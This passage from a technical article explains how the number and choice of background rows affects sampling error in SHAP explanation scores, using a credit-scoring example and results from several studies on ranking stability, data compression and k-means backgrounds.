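Whether a background has sampling error depends on which population it represents. If the bank wants to compare its applicant only with the people in its training set, using all of them as the background leaves no sampling error. If it wants to compare the applicant with applicants in general, the training set is itself a sample, so using all of it still leaves some sampling error.

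### A margin of error for each score

Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1 makes the error easy to calculate, because it shows that a marginal SHAP score is an average of single-reference scores. Suppose the bank draws N references independently, and the single-reference scores for a feature have a standard deviation of σ across the population. The variance of their average is

(1/N²) × Nσ² = σ²/N

so its standard deviation, called the standard error, is σ/√N. Averages of many independent draws are roughly normally distributed, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. With the sample's standard deviation, s, in place of the unknown σ, the 95% confidence interval is

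average score ± 1.96 × s/√N

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of N, so four times as many rows halve it and 100 times as many cut it to a tenth. Users can calculate the margin without extra model runs if they have kept the score from each comparison.

Suppose again that the bank's applicants have incomes spread evenly from 35 to 125, debts from 0 to 12 and years in the job from 2 to 8, and that the three are unrelated. The incomes then have a standard deviation of about 26. Each unit of income adds 0.6 points, so the single-reference scores for income have a standard deviation of about 15.6.

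| Background rows | Income (−12) | Debt (−3) | Years (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±6.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| 100 | ±3.1 | ±1.0 | ±0.7 |
| 400 | ±1.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.3 |
| 1,600 | ±0.8 | ±0.3 | ±0.2 |

The margins depend on how much the single-reference scores vary, so 100 rows may be enough for one feature but too few for another. The size of the population hardly matters unless the bank draws a large share of it.

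The interval can fail when a few unusual references produce most of a score. In the Adult Income example, capital gains scored −0.70 against 4.4% of the references and about zero against nearly all the others, for an average of −0.03. A random draw of 20 rows has a 41% chance of missing that 4.4% entirely. All 20 scores would then be close to zero, and the formula would give a very narrow interval around the wrong value. A draw of 100 rows will almost certainly include some of the 4.4%, but the standard error is still about 0.014, nearly half the size of the score.

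### Bicycle rentals and digit images

In Merrick and Taly's bicycle model, scores based on 100 references can be misleading. One random sample of that size gave the hour a score of −10, which suggests that 9 p.m. lowered the predicted number of rentals.

| Feature | 95% interval, 100 references | 95% interval, full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | −36 to 15 | 0.0 to 5.1 |
| Working day | −1 to 12 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

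The first interval for the hour implies that its single-reference scores have a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. The second interval is a tenth as wide, which by the square-root rule takes 100 times as many references, so the full test set must have roughly 10,000. Getting the hour's score to within one rental would take about 65,000 references.

To measure the error directly, Hentschel drew 1,000 random backgrounds of 101 rows each for the model f = (a − 1)² + b and recorded how much the average scores varied. The standard deviation was 13.5% of the typical score for a and 12.6% for b, close to the 13% and 12% or so that the square-root formula gives.

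In the digit test, Hentschel kept the network, the explained images and the sample of coalitions fixed and drew 1,000 sets of 100 background images. The scores typically differed by about 10% of their usual size from one set to another. The pixel rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, and two sets shared about 92% of their top ten pixels, so a picture of the scores would look much the same each time. By the same rule, using 400 images should reduce the typical difference from 10% to about 5%.

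A fixed background, such as a black image or the rows Hentschel selects for their near-average predictions, gives the same scores every time. This removes the error from drawing rows at random, but Hentschel acknowledges that a new training sample or a refitted model could still change the scores.

### Error from sampling coalitions

When a model has too many features for SHAP to evaluate every coalition, the choice of coalitions adds a second source of error to the scores. Kernel SHAP uses the same sampled coalitions for every background row, so adding rows doesn't remove this error. Adding coalitions also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample of rows.

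Merrick and Taly derive an interval that covers both errors. For each reference, they draw a separate random sample of the orders in which features can join and use it to roughly estimate the single-reference score. The spread of these estimates reflects the choice of both references and orders, so the formula for the interval stays the same. The method requires each estimate to be right on average and the two kinds of sampling to be independent, so it doesn't apply when all the references share one sample of coalitions.

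The shapr software of Jullum and colleagues adjusts only the number of coalitions. It starts with a small sample and estimates the variance of the scores by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the coalitions already evaluated. If the variance is too high, it adds more coalitions and checks again. The scores can pass this check even when there are too few background rows.

### How often the main reasons change

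In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) used records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions to test the effect of using more background rows. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from measurements such as age, blood pressure and platelet count. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds and explained the predictions for 13,476 admissions.

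The variance of the scores for age, summed over these admissions, was 153 with 100 background rows, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. For the median variable, this variance fell about thirteenfold between 100 and 1,000 rows, somewhat more than the tenfold fall the square-root rule implies.

The overall ranking of the 21 variables was less stable. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and compared the quarters between draws. With 1,000 rows, the quarters had mostly the same members, with an average overlap of 0.92, where 1 means identical. A stricter measure, which counts matching pairs of neighbors in the ranking, averaged only 0.64, up from 0.43 with 100 rows.

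Both measures were higher for the most and least important variables than for those in between. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks variables at the extremes more reliably. Some of this pattern would appear even if every variable were equally unstable, because a variable can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, first posted in January 2026 and revised in October, examines individual explanations. It uses four datasets on credit, income and diabetes, and five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks. In the main test, the researchers explained each case five times, using a new background of 100 rows for each run, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table gives results for an FT-Transformer, a kind of neural network, with random backgrounds.

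| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the top feature changed in five runs | Pairs of runs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

The last column ignores the order of the three features and counts a pair as different if even one feature changed. The scores themselves changed little. On Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fall seriously behind on payments, many features have similar scores, so a small error can reorder them. A lender that reports only the top reason could therefore give many of these borrowers a different reason after a new draw, even though the model and the application are unchanged.

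The top-ranked features can change between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. In one German Credit case, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account and credit history in another. No feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. This is an extreme example, since in the median German Credit case, three features made the top three in at least four runs.

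Adding background rows reduced the disagreement, but slowly. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Using sixteen times as many rows should have cut the standard error to a quarter. The model has ten features, and the researchers used enough coalitions to cover all 1,024, so the remaining disagreement came from the choice of rows.

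Two of the smaller datasets help distinguish error due to sampling background rows from error due to sampling coalitions. For diabetes, disagreement fell to about zero when every run used all 313 training rows, because the calculation also covered every coalition. For German Credit, the neural networks' top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs when every run used all 790 training rows. Its 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of them.

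The researchers also retrained the models with different random seeds. On the two smaller datasets, this generally changed the explanations more than drawing new background rows did, but on the two larger datasets it changed them less.

Results averaged over many cases can look much steadier. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) applies Kernel SHAP to models of alkali-activated slag, a material made from an industrial by-product. It compares backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows, averaging the size of each feature's scores over the test cases and ten train-test splits. The averages and rankings barely changed. This supports using a small background to produce that overall ranking, but the scores for a single slag sample could still vary a good deal.

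### Random rows, cluster centers and compressed samples

A better choice of rows can reduce the error without making the background larger. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) propose "compress then explain", which uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small set of real rows whose overall distribution stays close to that of the full dataset. A random draw may include too many high earners, for example, and kernel thinning is designed to avoid such imbalances. It reduced 20,000 rows to 128 in less than a second.

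Baniecki and colleagues compared the resulting scores with those from a much larger background, repeating each test 33 times. The table shows Kernel SHAP's average error on four datasets, in units that differ by dataset.

| Dataset | Random rows | Compressed rows | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Synthetic data | 13 | 8 | 38% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 23 | 14 | 39% |
| FICO home equity | 67 | 41 | 39% |

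By the square-root rule, random sampling would need about 2.7 times as many rows to cut its error by 39%. This fits Baniecki and colleagues' tests of several explanation methods, in which compression often gave the same accuracy with a half to a third of the rows.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* later tested whether compression also makes rankings more stable and found mixed results. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top features fell from 42.9% to 32.0%. On German Credit and the diabetes data, it rose slightly, to 4.9% and 7.3%. Smaller average errors don't guarantee a stable ranking when several features have nearly equal scores.

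K-means cluster centers vary little from run to run, but they may not match any real case, and they leave out the variation inside each cluster. Unless the model is linear, losing that variation can change the scores.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares backgrounds of 100 rows or centers with the full training set. These are the results for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit:

| Background | Made of real cases? | Top three differ from the full-background result |
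|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Yes | 6% |
| Compressed rows | Yes | 16% |
| K-means centers | Not always | 89% |

The k-means explanations were consistent with one another but usually differed from the full-background scores they were meant to approximate. Across the five kinds of model, their average distance from those scores was about three to eight times that of explanations using random rows. Kernel SHAP weights each center by the size of its cluster, but according to the study, Permutation SHAP, another version in the same package, weights all centers equally, which could move the scores further from the full-background result.

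Random rows are therefore a sensible default, and compressed rows are worth trying when each model run takes a lot of computation. Anyone using k-means centers needs to compare them with the full background before relying on them. A selectively chosen background can also mislead an auditor, even if every run gives the same scores.

### Checking for convergence

A bank can find out whether it has enough rows by testing a few dozen cases before it explains them all:

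1. Fix the model and the reference population, and decide which result has to be stable, such as each applicant's main reason.
2. Draw 100 rows at random, calculate the scores, and repeat with four new draws. The bank should draw the rows itself, since SHAP's own subsampling picks the same rows each time by default.
3. Count how often the main reason or a score's sign changes, and measure the spread of each score across the five runs.
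4. If the results vary too much, use 400 rows and repeat. The spread should fall by about half. If it doesn't, keep the rows fixed and increase the number of coalitions.
5. Explain a few of the cases with all the available rows and check that the results agree.

The pilot also gives an estimate of the computing time, which is proportional to the number of background rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, one run on 9,000 borrowers with 100 rows took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. At that rate, explaining 50 borrowers five times would take about 40 minutes.

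To check whether one feature really ranks above another, the bank should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. It subtracts one feature's score from the other's in each single-reference comparison, then applies the same formula to the differences. Debt scores −3 and years in the job −2, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 6.2. With 100 randomly drawn rows, the margin is ±1.2, which is larger than the gap of 1, and about one in 18 such draws would put the features in the wrong order.

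The number of rows needed for a given margin is

N = (1.96 × s / margin)²

For a margin of 1, this gives about 150 rows. If two features' scores are too close to separate with the number of rows the bank can process, the bank can report them as tied.
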